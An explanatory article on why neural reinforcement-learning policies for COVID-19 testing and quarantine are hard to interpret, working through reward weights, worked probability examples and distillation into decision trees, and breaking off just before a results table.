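# Interpretability and public trust in neural reinforcement-learning policies for public health decisions

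## What is a neural testing and quarantine policy, and who acts on it?

A neural testing and quarantine policy is a computer program that recommends, each day during an outbreak, which exposed people should take a test and which should stay at home. Suppose a contact tracer has three tests and the names of ten people who spent time with an infected person. The program provides a ranked list of the ten, without reasons for the order. The tracer can test the first three people or depart from the list because of something a contact said on the phone.

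*Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Multi-Cluster Outbreak Control* (Peng and Perrault, 2026) presents a system that produces this kind of ranking for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten people form what Peng and Perrault call a cluster, the group of close contacts exposed by one infected person. The system estimates the value of testing each contact today and subtracts the estimated value of not testing them to get the marginal test value. It ranks the contacts from all active clusters together and assigns tests from the top until the day's supply runs out. Nobody with a marginal test value of zero or less gets a test, so the tracer's third test may go unused even though eight people remain untested. The quarantine rule is simpler. A contact should stay at home whenever the estimated chance that they are infectious exceeds a fixed threshold.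 Peng and Perrault intend the system to support human judgement, and all their experiments took place in simulation.

### How a program learns to rank people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that raise a total reward over time. The state is the description of the situation that the program receives. For one contact, it includes recent symptoms, past tests and their results. An action is one of the available choices, here to test or not to test, and the reward is a number that scores what happens next. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, as distinct from a public policy that a government adopts.

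Values such as those behind the tracer's list have a standard definition, which Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, set out. The action value, or Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

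Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A Q-value is a forecast of rewards over the coming days, so a tracer cannot check it against anything observable today.

The program starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it goes. Suppose its current estimate for testing in some state is −0.50. It tries the action, receives a reward of −0.10, and lands in a state whose best action has an estimated value of −0.30. With γ close to 1, this step gives a new estimate of about −0.40. The program moves its old estimate a fraction of the way there, say to −0.49, and repeats the process many times.

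When there are few states, a table can hold all the values. Iannucci and colleagues used a table for a policy that picks one of four levels of restriction for England every ten days. They sorted the number of occupied intensive-care beds into groups and stored one value for each pair of group and restriction level. A contact's state includes estimated probabilities that can take any value between 0 and 1, so it does not fit into a table, and a neural network is used instead. The network is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the formula's outputs are close to the corrected values. Some designers train a network to output the action instead of the values. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed thirteen studies, of which five used value-based methods, four trained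 the policy directly and four combined the two.

Trial and error on a real outbreak would be impractical or unethical, as Bolshov and Chumachenko note, so researchers train and score the policy in a simulator, a computer model of an outbreak. Peng and Perrault extended the simulator from *Using Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Cluster-Level Optimization of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It generates clusters of 2 to 40 contacts and follows each for 30 days, with the first intervention on day 3. An ordinary infected person has a 3 percent chance of passing the virus to a given contact, but about 11 percent of the people who start a cluster are 24 times as infectious. Tests detect 71 percent of infections and take a day to come back. Most of these figures came from research early in the pandemic, but Peng and colleagues assumed the delays and the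 range of cluster sizes, so a good score shows only that a policy does well under those assumptions.

The simulator records who is infected, but the policy does not receive that information because no tracer would have it. Feng, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforced Contact Tracing and Epidemic Intervention* that policymakers cannot distinguish people who are still uninfected from those who carry the virus without symptoms. This problem is called partial observability. Peng and colleagues addressed it by training a separate network to estimate each contact's infection probability, the chance that the contact is infectious on a given day, from the symptoms and test results across the whole cluster. Other people's results matter because a second positive test makes it more likely that the person who started the cluster was one of the few highly infectious people.

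### What the score rewards

The policy's aim, in both Peng and colleagues' work and Peng and Perrault's, is to make the following number as high as possible for each cluster:

−(S1 + α2·S2 + α3·S3) / N

- S1 is the number of days that infectious people spend outside quarantine.
- S2 is the number of days that uninfected people spend in quarantine.
- S3 is the testing cost, at one unit per test.
- N is the number of contacts, which puts large and small clusters on the same scale.

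The minus sign turns penalties into a reward, so a perfect score is zero. The weights α2 and α3 set how much a needless quarantine day and a test count, relative to one infectious day outside quarantine. Peng and Perrault mostly used α2 = 0.1 and α3 = 0.05. A cluster of ten with 2 infectious days outside quarantine, 15 needless quarantine days and 12 tests would score −(2 + 1.5 + 0.6)/10, or −0.41.

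Peng and colleagues interpret 1/α2 as how many days of quarantine for uninfected people the designers will accept, at most, in return for isolating one infectious person for one more day. At α2 = 0.1, the limit is ten days.

The same weight, α2, sets the threshold for quarantine. Let p be a contact's infection probability. A day of quarantine has an expected harm of α2 × (1 − p), because it does harm only if the contact is uninfected. Leaving the contact free has an expected harm of p. Quarantine therefore does less harm on average whenever p exceeds α2/(1 + α2), which at α2 = 0.1 is 1/11, or about 9 percent. So the rule quarantines a contact with a 10 percent infection probability, although nine in ten such people are uninfected. Peng and colleagues proved that the rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact and quarantine always works. Peng and Perrault list among their system's limitations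 that it does not account for people who fail to comply.

The line also helps to explain why a ranked list can look wrong to the tracer using it. Suppose one contact has a 60 percent chance of being infected and another has a 10 percent chance, and ignore the wait for results. A negative test lowers the first contact's chance only to about 31 percent, because the test misses 29 percent of infections. That is still far above the line, so the contact stays at home whatever the result. A negative test lowers the second contact's chance to about 3 percent, and that person can go free. Counting one day only, testing the second contact saves about 0.06 points, slightly more than the 0.05-point penalty for a test, while testing the first saves nothing. A trained network also weighs the following days, so its order may differ, but the list is still not meant to run from the most to the least likely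 case.

The value of α2, the penalty for each needless day of quarantine, can change which policy scores better. Peng and colleagues scored two crude policies alongside their own, using the same simulated disease at two values of α2. At α2 = 0.05, quarantining every contact throughout scored about −1.1 per contact, and quarantining nobody scored about −2.5. At α2 = 0.2, quarantining everybody dropped to −4.3, while quarantining nobody still scored −2.5.

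Somebody has to choose α2 before training starts. Peng and colleagues took the weights as given and conceded that setting them in practice is hard. α2 depends on the stage of the outbreak and on what the public will tolerate, and a cluster in a nursing home may call for a lower value because the contacts' own contacts are at high risk. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), a survey of 19 papers, describes a lockdown policy whose designers made a similar choice, giving a weight of 1 to each day of lockdown, 1 to each infection and 2.5 to each death. Liu and colleagues warn that combining lives and livelihoods into a single sum can hide other reasonable trade-offs, especially if the weights are poor. Still, α2 is one number that anyone can read and dispute, unlike anything inside the network.

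### One person or a whole region

Peng and Perrault's system makes decisions for individuals, while other policies set restrictions for everyone in an area. Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, trained networks to open or close schools week by week in British districts during a simulated influenza pandemic. Liu and colleagues describe a Greek border-testing system that falls between these two approaches, since it allocated tests among types of traveller.

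The two problems differ enough that Bolshov and Chumachenko left contact tracing and resource allocation out of their review, saying that these have different targets, goals and methods. According to Feng and colleagues, group-level control ignores each person's circumstances, so it can restrict people needlessly or let infections through, while individual control has to choose among an enormous number of possible decisions. Peng and colleagues allow four actions for each contact, which gives more than a million combinations for a cluster of ten, so they apply one policy to each contact separately.

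The need for reasons also differs between region-wide policies and those that select individuals. A minister who receives a weekly recommendation on schools has time to consult advisers, and the decision applies to every family in the district. A tracer may work through dozens of names a day, and each decision selects one person over another. Evidence that officials accept a region-wide policy would therefore be a poor guide to whether tracers would accept a ranked list, or whether the people on it would.

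### Who acts on the output

HIV testing gives a fairly concrete example of who might use such a list. *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion* (Kangaslahti, Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding who should take the next scarce HIV test as people refer their contacts to a clinic. Unlike Peng and Perrault's network, the method generates many possible versions of the contacts not yet known and averages the value of each test across them. Its output is much the same, a next person to test. The team, which includes researchers from the World Health Organization and the University of the Witwatersrand, aims to use it in South African clinics that are short of kits and staff, where clinic workers would have to act on it.

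Those workers are frontline decision-makers, as are contact tracers and local health officers. They decide about one person at a time, so they ask why one contact comes before another and whether information the program lacks is reason enough to change the order. An agency epidemiologist reviews thousands of decisions together and asks whether the policy behaves sensibly across outbreaks, including outbreaks unlike those in the simulator. The accountable official, who approves the system and answers for the results, has to ask whether the trade-offs, starting with the ten needless days, are defensible in public. The person tested or quarantined asks why they were selected and what to do if the reason given is wrong.

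A good answer for one of them can be useless to another. The proof behind the 9 percent line may satisfy the epidemiologist but is little help to a healthy person who has just lost a week's wages.

Peng and Perrault acknowledge that their network's testing decisions are not directly interpretable for individuals, and write that this "may limit trust and adoption in practice". They cite earlier work on explainability in healthcare to support this, but did not measure trust or adoption themselves, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis.

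### Interpretability, explanation, trust and reliance

A policy is interpretable if a person can read its rule and apply it directly. For example, alongside their table of Q-values, Iannucci and colleagues give a rule that sets the level of restriction according to whether the number of occupied intensive-care beds has crossed certain thresholds. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's decision, produced afterwards without changing the network. For the tracer, it might be a note that a contact ranked first mainly because two others in the cluster had fallen ill. Such a note can be clear and plausible but still wrong about what drove the ranking. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

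A system can be interpretable in one part and opaque in another. Peng and Perrault call their ranking step interpretable because tests go to the people with the highest marginal test value, but they also say that the individual decisions are not interpretable. Both statements are true, since anyone can follow the sorting but a neural network produces the values being sorted. The quarantine rule similarly applies a simple threshold to an infection probability that is much harder to explain.

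*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. When time is short, a tracer may ignore the list despite trusting it because they can't stop to open the program, or follow it despite doubting it because they have no time to do anything else.

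People can trust automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation where it fails. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the opposite error, and their example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and put the benefits at risk. The aim is calibrated trust, which in practice means relying on advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

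Researchers have often blurred attitude and behaviour when measuring trust. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make AI decisions understandable to people), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments on trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as how often participants followed the machine. Explanations made them follow it more often. In the other, people examined an algorithm for university admissions and filled in a questionnaire. Seeing the algorithm's inner workings improved their understanding but did not change their reported trust. Scharowski and colleagues argue that mixing the two kinds of measure may be one reason findings on transparency and trust conflict. They recommend measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour, and suggest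 that studies could do both. In an older experiment they cite, participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

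## Why is it hard to say why one person was chosen?

Suppose a woman on the tracer's list belongs to a cluster of ten, started coughing yesterday and has not been tested. Several neural networks turn those facts into her place on the list, but nobody specified how a cough should affect the output of any of them. Training set their weights without recording the reasons for their values.

### From a cough to an action in the 2023 system

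In the system that Peng and colleagues built, the network that estimates infection probabilities (the infection estimator) receives a separate table for each contact, with nine rows and a column for each of 30 days. Three rows record whether the contact had symptoms, whether they took a test and whether the previous day's test was positive. Four describe the cluster: its size, how many people have symptoms, how many took a test the day before and how many of those tests were positive. The remaining two rows number the days and mark which are still to come. In a cluster of ten, the other nine people appear in a contact's table only as part of these totals.

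The estimator is a convolutional network, a type that engineers mostly use for images. It slides small grids of weights, each nine rows high and two days wide, along the table. At every position, it multiplies the 18 numbers under a grid by the grid's 18 weights and adds the results. A final layer combines these sums into 30 probabilities, one for each day. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities come close to the simulator's record of who was infectious when.

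Her cough therefore contributes to several sums, along with the cluster size and the day number, and the final layer combines those sums. No single weight represents a medical idea such as "a cough soon after exposure".

A separate action network then chooses one of four actions: do nothing, quarantine her, test her, or test her and quarantine her only if the result is positive. The network has two layers of 128 units and roughly 20,000 weights. Its inputs are the estimated probabilities for the past three days and the next three, her recent symptoms, tests and results, and a few totals for the cluster. The cough therefore affects the choice both directly, as a symptom, and indirectly, through the six probabilities. An epidemiologist who wanted to know how much the cough counted would have to account for both effects.

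### The same contact in the 2026 system

Peng and Perrault kept an infection estimator but gave the quarantine decision to a fixed threshold, so that the network they trained by RL decides only about tests. This scoring network receives 16 numbers for each contact:

- six estimated infection probabilities, for the past three days and the next three
- three entries for symptoms over the past three days
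- three entries for whether the contact took a test on each of those days
- three entries for the results
- the current price of a test

None of the 16 numbers records her age, her job or who she lives with. If she tells the tracer that she looks after her elderly father, the tracer has nowhere to enter it.

The scoring network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It accepts a list of any length, which suits clusters of different sizes, and computes each contact's result partly from the other contacts on the list. It represents each contact with 256 numbers, which three layers update in turn. It then outputs two values for each contact, one for testing and one for not testing, which give that contact's marginal test value.

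What happens next depends on how many tests there are. Suppose 60 contacts across all clusters have a positive marginal test value and the day's supply is 40. A third network, the controller, then sets the cost multiplier m:

apparent price of a test = m × true price

With a true price of 0.05 and a multiplier of 1.5, the apparent price is 0.075. The scoring network scores everyone again at that price, and fewer people score above zero. If more than 40 still do, the program ranks them and gives tests to the top 40. On days when supply covers demand, the multiplier does not affect who gets a test.

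The controller works from summary data. It receives eight numbers about the whole system, such as the share of clusters that are active and whether tests ran short the day before, and 17 numbers about each cluster, including its size, its age, and the average and highest infection probabilities in it. With 40 clusters, the controller takes in 688 numbers and outputs one.

Peng and Perrault call the price signal interpretable, which is partly true. An official can see that tests count at one and a half times their normal price today, but not why the controller set the price at that level. The scoring network is less interpretable, and they concede that its testing decisions "are not directly interpretable at the individual level".

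### A one-line rule that rests on an estimate

The quarantine rule seems easier to explain because it fits on one line: the woman stays home if her infection probability, p, exceeds α2/(1 + α2), which is 0.091 at α2 = 0.1. Peng and colleagues also worked out the threshold for when quarantine has its own cost and sometimes fails. By their formula, if one quarantine in five fails and each costs 0.05, the same as a test, the threshold rises to about 0.15. Failures alone would not change it, because they reduce the harm and the benefit of quarantine in the same proportion.

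An official can therefore check everything in the rule except p, which comes from the infection estimator. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that p is exact. Peng and colleagues support the estimator with an AUC of about 0.95, which means that if someone picked one infectious and one non-infectious case at random, the estimator would give the infectious one the higher probability about 95 times in 100. That is a good result, but AUC measures only the order of the probabilities, so it can be high even when the threshold falls in the wrong place. If every probability were half as large, the AUC would stay at 0.95, but a contact at 0.15 would drop to 0.075 and go free.

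The estimate also depends on which tests the policy ordered during training. Peng and colleagues first trained the estimator on 200 simulated clusters in which a simple starting policy chose the tests. If the policy learned through RL tested people differently, they retrained the estimator on the new testing pattern. Medical facts alone therefore can't fully explain her 0.15, even though it is the most medical-looking number in the system.

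### Why the less likely case can get the test

The ranking for tests is harder to justify to a tracer than the quarantine rule, because testing a likely case may have no value. The calculation below simplifies the problem to one step, assuming that the result arrives at once, only today counts, and α2 is 0.1. As in the simulator, the test detects 71 percent of infections (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of uninfected people (its specificity).

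Suppose the coughing woman has an infection probability of 0.60 and a man in the same cluster has one of 0.15. Both are above 0.091, so without a test both stay at home. A test cannot change anything for her, since even a negative result leaves her at 0.31. If he tests negative, his probability becomes

(0.15 × 0.29) / (0.15 × 0.29 + 0.85 × 0.99) = 0.049

which is below the threshold, and he goes free.

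His test does good when he is uninfected and the result releases him, and it does harm when he is infected and the test misses it. The saving for the day is

0.1 × 0.85 × 0.99 − 0.15 × 0.29 = 0.084 − 0.044 = 0.04.

The same arithmetic for other contacts gives this pattern:

| Infection probability | Without a test | After a negative test | After a positive test | Saving today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
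| 0.60 | at home | 0.31, at home | at home | 0 |
| 0.30 | at home | 0.11, at home | at home | 0 |
| 0.15 | at home | 0.05, free | at home | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | free | 0.03, free | at home | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | free | 0.01, free | at home | 0.01 |

Tests are most valuable near the threshold and have no value above about 0.25. A clinic might well want the coughing woman tested anyway, to start treatment or trace her own contacts, but the reward includes neither benefit.

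The man's test is also hard to explain. It saves 0.04 today but costs 0.05, so by this calculation he should not get one either. Only contacts between about 0.07 and 0.13 should. A trained network may still recommend the test, because a man released today probably does not have to stay at home tomorrow. If his situation stayed the same for two days, the test would save 0.08, which is more than it costs.

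So the reason for testing him is the benefit expected on future days. The marginal test value adds the benefits from all days into one number, which doesn't show how much came from today, tomorrow or next week.

### A test on one person can be for the benefit of others

Some of the value may not concern the man. In the simulator, contacts of the rare highly infectious people have a 73 percent chance of infection, instead of 3 percent. Because any infected person could be one of them, every contact has about an 11 percent chance before any symptoms or tests, just above the quarantine threshold.

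Now suppose that one member of a new cluster of ten tests negative. A highly infectious source becomes less likely, and the chance that each of the other nine is infected falls to about 7 percent, so all nine can go free. Over one day, if everyone infected is treated as infectious, the test saves about 0.06 points through the person tested and about 0.19 through the other nine. Peng and Perrault train on a reward for the whole cluster, so a network can learn to include this benefit to others in a person's score. Most people would understand the reason "We can learn about your colleagues from your test." But the program does not output it, and a tracer who looks only at the man's own symptoms and results could not guess it.

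Whether the man gets a test also depends on people outside his cluster. One setting that Peng and Perrault tried had 20 clusters and 40 tests a day. Clusters in the simulator have 21 members on average, so around 420 people would compete for those tests if all 20 clusters were active at once. Suppose the man ranks thirty-eighth, and then a new cluster appears at a school across the city. If ten of its members score higher than he does, he drops to forty-eighth and gets no test, though nothing about him or his cluster has changed.

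The cost multiplier also makes a person's selection depend on strangers, though less visibly. It is one of the scoring network's 16 inputs, and the network mixes it with the other 15, so a change in the multiplier can reorder people as well as change the length of the list. If a higher multiplier instead lowered everyone's score equally, it would shorten the list without changing the order. Peng and Perrault added a penalty in training to stop a higher multiplier from leading to more tests, but the penalty does not fix the order in which people lose tests.

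A full answer to the man's question would therefore include the symptoms and test results of people he has never met. It would be long, and a tracer could not give it to him without breaching those people's confidentiality.

### Choices made before training

Two contacts can also change places because of decisions that designers took long before the outbreak reached either of them. The weight α2, the penalty for a needless day of quarantine, is the clearest case. Take the man at 0.15 again and change nothing except α2:

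- At α2 = 0.05, the threshold is 0.048. A negative test leaves him at 0.049, so he stays at home whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.
- At α2 = 0.1, a negative test releases him, and the test saves 0.04.
- At α2 = 0.2, the threshold is 0.167 and he is free without a test. A test could now catch an infection that would otherwise go unnoticed, and it saves about 0.10.

His symptoms are the same throughout, but his score changes with a judgement about how bad it is to confine a healthy person. Peng and Perrault similarly note that when quarantine carries almost no penalty, everybody stays at home and tests add little.

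In their main experiments, they fixed α2 at 0.1 during training and did not give it to the network as an input. Anyone can read the value in the paper, but its effect is spread across the network's weights, so no one can tell which part of a score comes from it. They also trained a version that takes α2 as an input, with values between 0 and 0.5, and it performed about as well as networks each trained for a single value. With that version, an official could at least change α2 and see whether the man's place on the list changes.

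The simulator's assumptions also affect the scores. It assumes that some people are 24.4 times as infectious as others, a figure chosen in earlier modelling to reproduce the uneven spread of SARS-CoV-2. With that figure, one confirmed infection among the contacts raises the chance that each of the others is infected from about 11 percent to about 56 percent, again leaving symptoms and timing aside. If the true figure were 5, the chance would rise only from about 4 percent to about 8 percent, and the others would remain below the quarantine threshold. The value chosen for this one parameter could therefore keep a group of healthy people at home for days.

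Peng and colleagues assume that an uninfected person has a 1 percent chance of showing symptoms, such as a cough, on any given day. During a bad cold season the real figure could be much higher, and an estimator trained on 1 percent would treat the woman's cough as stronger evidence of infection than it is. Its output would not reveal the error, because her inputs would look like thousands of others from training.

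Both papers list these assumptions, and an epidemiologist could question each one. But it is hard to connect them to the choice of a particular person. To find out whether someone is on the list because of the 24.4 figure, a team would have to change the figure, retrain the system and compare the results.

### Two training runs, two accounts

Training also introduces chance, because a network starts from random weights and tries random actions as it learns. Peng and colleagues trained the action network from six random starting points, compared the results in 100 evaluation runs and kept the best. If a different network had performed best, the woman might have received a different recommendation on the same evidence.

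Even the best run seems to have fallen short at times. When the penalty was low for quarantine (0.05) and high for tests (0.2), the full version scored −1.13 per contact, worse than the −0.99 of a version that could not order tests. The full version could have matched that score by never ordering a test, but training did not find that policy. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure could improve. Some recommended tests therefore had no justification even under the policy's own reward, and an explanation that assumed a good reason for every test would be wrong about them.

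Peng and Perrault report scores that look steadier. They averaged their results over five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and their margins are mostly 0.01 or 0.02 points. But a score averaged over many clusters can stay the same even when people near the cut-off change places.

Even networks that make identical decisions can differ in how they reach them. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for it in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to copy the same expert policy, changing only the random seed, and used a verification program to work out everything each network could do in the task. Eighty-two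 of them behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

Gross and colleagues then measured how strongly a small change in each of the ten inputs affected each network's output, and ranked the inputs by importance. The 21 networks they list, out of 82, have nine different rankings. The differences are small. All nine rankings put the marker for whether the task is finished first, but fuel is second in some and third in others, and the taxi's position also varies. Which input ranks second therefore depends on the random seed.

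The hidden differences mattered once the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five networks that had behaved identically over five jobs and tested them on seven. One still succeeded every time, another succeeded 94 percent of the time, a third 18 percent, and the other two always failed. Their behavior over five jobs could not have predicted these differences. Similarly, an outbreak policy's performance on one variant of a virus might not show how it will perform on the next.

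This evidence comes from a toy problem, and the networks learned by imitation, whereas the outbreak policies learned by trial and error. It shows that the effect can occur in policies that make decisions in sequence, but not how large it would be in a testing policy. For deep learning more generally, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports that models with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different subsets of their inputs, and that their explanations could differ even when their predictions agreed. If a health agency retrained its policy, the woman could keep the same place on the list while the explanation for it changed.

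### When the whole contact network counts

The systems described so far treat each cluster as a separate group. Other policies work on a graph, in which each person is a point and each contact is a line between two points. A graph neural network represents each person with a set of numbers, which it repeatedly updates by combining them with the numbers of that person's contacts. Each round brings in information from people further away. This can improve decisions, but a person's score then depends on many more people.

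The benefit is easiest to see in an example from Meirom, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks*. Ann is probably infected and has m1 other contacts. She has met Bob, who has m2 other contacts, and passed the virus to him with probability p. From tomorrow, any infected person will infect everybody they meet. There is one test today, a positive result removes that person from circulation, and the next test comes too late to help. Counting only the other contacts, and taking Ann's infection as given:

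- Testing Ann leaves p × m2 expected infections, from Bob if he already has the virus.
- Testing Bob leaves m1 infections from Ann, plus (1 − p) × m2 if he was still healthy and catches the virus from her afterwards.

Testing Bob is better when 2p is at least 1 + m1/m2. If p = 0.8 and Ann has five other contacts while Bob has 20, testing Ann leaves 16 expected infections and testing Bob leaves 9. Bob gets the test because he has more contacts, even though he is less likely to be infected.

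Comparing two people with one formula is still manageable, but the neural network that Meirom and colleagues trained has to weigh such trade-offs across a whole population. Part of it carries information between people who are far apart in the contact network. If someone at the end of a chain of contacts tests positive, the virus must have come along the chain, so the scores of people several steps away can change at once. A tracer might see a contact jump up the list because of a test result from someone that contact had not recently met. The inputs for each person also include several measures of how central they are in the contact network, and some random numbers. Peng and colleagues object to graph policies on more practical grounds, because these policies assume that somebody knows the entire contact network at each step, which tracers rarely do.

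Feng and colleagues went further and gave each person their own thresholds. Their system, IDRLECA, first calculates a person's infection probability from the places they have visited. A graph network then outputs three thresholds for that person, which divide the probability scale into four ranges, each with its own measure: no restriction, confinement to the home district, quarantine from strangers, or complete isolation. The system was meant to give stricter measures to people with a higher infection probability. But because thresholds differ between people, someone with a higher probability may face a milder measure than someone with a lower one.

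In one case study by Feng and colleagues, on day 20 of a simulation, the system quarantined a person with an infection probability of 0.004 and imposed the milder confinement on someone with 0.34. The single threshold of 0.091 would have left the first person free and kept the second at home. Feng and colleagues explain that the first person had more contacts over the previous five days, so the network took into account a greater risk of catching the virus and passing it on. Two days later that person turned out to be infected. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after looking at the case, and the network output only the cut-offs. One successful case also doesn't show how many other people with a probability of 0.004 the system quarantined unnecessarily.

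In the HIV method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, a patient can score higher and move up the list because of partners that the program invented for them. The program generates 24 versions of the contacts not yet known, each reaching up to three steps beyond the people already in the network, and gives every invented contact 72 yes-or-no attributes covering things like gender, sexual orientation and occupation. A clinic worker would struggle to explain a ranking made this way, and some patients might find the true explanation offensive.

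Researchers have to check case by case whether the additional complexity is worth it. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared several methods on records of 778 people, using a scale that gives higher scores for finding infections earlier. A graph network trained by RL scored 0.603, even though the researchers let it train on the structure of the same contact network they used for scoring. A simple classifier that used only each person's own attributes scored 0.616. Their own method, which included invented partners, scored 0.674.

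## Can the trained network be turned into rules on paper?

No one can tell from a network's weights why it chose an action, but anyone who runs the network can see which action it chose. Distillation trains a simpler model to copy those choices. The simpler model is usually a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends at a leaf that gives an action. If a small tree copied the network well enough, a health agency could print it on one sheet, and a tracer could follow it without a computer.

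### Fitting a tree to a network

In the simplest procedure, researchers run the network in the simulator and record the facts about each contact on each day, together with the action the network chose. They then fit a decision tree to the record. The fitting program tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the actions. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action in a group, so a group with only one action scores zero.

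Suppose the record holds 100 decisions, half of them "quarantine" and half "do nothing". Its impurity is 0.5. Asking whether the contact had symptoms in the past two days splits the record into a group of 40 decisions with 36 quarantines and a group of 60 with 14. The average impurity drops to about 0.29. The program then looks for the best next question within each group and stops at a set depth, the maximum number of questions on any path.

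A tree made this way has learned only from situations the network encountered. Once the tree chooses the actions, one mistake can lead to a situation that the record does not cover, and then to more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a copy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. In the simulator that Peng and colleagues built, a policy acts on 28 days. A tree that errs once in 50 decisions would make about 0.6 mistakes per contact if one mistake did not lead to others, and almost 16 in the worst case.

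Ross and colleagues' remedy is a loop called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record situations and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree choose the actions in new simulated outbreaks, and record the situations it reaches.
4. Look up what the network would have done in each of those situations, and add the answers to the record.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole record and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best on fresh cases.

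Step 4 matters most. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as checking whether the expert agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. This would be slow with a human expert, but a network can process thousands of queries in seconds.

The risk of the tree drifting into unfamiliar situations is probably smaller in the outbreak simulator than the worst case suggests. Peng and colleagues fix who becomes infected, and when, before the policy acts, so a wrong quarantine decision lowers the score but doesn't change the tree's later inputs. Only tests change those, because their results become inputs. In a real outbreak, a wrongly released contact could infect a colleague, and mistakes could compound in a way this simulator leaves out.

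### Why a close copy can still do badly

Fidelity, the share of decisions on which the tree and the network agree, counts every disagreement equally, but some disagreements affect the score more than others. In the quarantine rule, suppose α2, the penalty for a needless day at home, is 0.1 and only one day is counted. For a contact with a 10 percent infection probability, the expected penalty is 0.09 with quarantine and 0.10 without it, so the wrong choice adds 0.01. For a contact at 60 percent, the expected penalties are 0.04 and 0.60, so the wrong choice adds 0.56.

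Over 1,000 decisions, one tree differs from the network 20 times, each time by freeing a contact at 60 percent. It has 98 percent fidelity and loses 11.2 points. Another tree differs 200 times, always about contacts at 10 percent. It has 80 percent fidelity but loses only 2 points.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved that a policy's agreement with an expert can be an almost completely misleading guide to the reward it earns. In their example, the expert walks left along a corridor and steps down at one spot to collect a reward. The right-hand end of the corridor gives nearly as large a reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

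Their method, VIPER, keeps the DAgger loop but changes what the tree learns from. Before each fit, it resamples the record so that a situation appears in proportion to

value of the best action − value of the worst action.

If the only choices were quarantine and freedom, the contact at 60 percent would appear 56 times as often as the contact at 10 percent. This concentrates the tree's few questions on cases where a mistake does real harm. VIPER can also handle the network that Peng and colleagues trained in 2023, which chooses actions without estimating their values. In place of those values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action.

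The weighting makes trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while DAgger needed 7,967. Even 769 nodes are far too many for a sheet of paper. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could verify, which is easier to achieve than trees a person could read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

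For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make that mistake, so the copying had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and the program then proved that it never loses. A distilled tree is therefore a new policy that needs its own tests, but people can repair it by hand.

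### The test on simulated outbreaks

Peng and colleagues stopped after the first two steps. They ran their network 100 times in the simulator, recorded its actions and fitted trees, without the DAgger loop or VIPER's weighting. The trees use facts that a tracer could write down. The paper mentions nine and lists eight:

- days since exposure
- days since a positive test
- days since symptoms
- yesterday's test result
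- whether the contact took a test yesterday
- the number of contacts in the cluster with symptoms today
- the number of positive tests in the cluster so far
- the size of the cluster

The list does not include an infection probability, so a tree replaces both the infection estimator and the network that chooses actions. Each leaf holds one of five actions: quarantine alone, quarantine with a test, a test alone, neither, or a test followed by quarantine only if the result is positive.

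The team compared policies in nine settings, combining three values of α2 with three values of α3, the cost of a test. Two of the other policies are already readable. The symptom rule quarantines anyone who had symptoms the day before. The other follows the December 2020 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It quarantines people with symptoms for ten days and tests everyone else on day 5. Those who test negative and stay free of symptoms can leave on day 8, and those who test positive stay in quarantine for 14 days after exposure.

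The scores below are averages over 30 random clusters, multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

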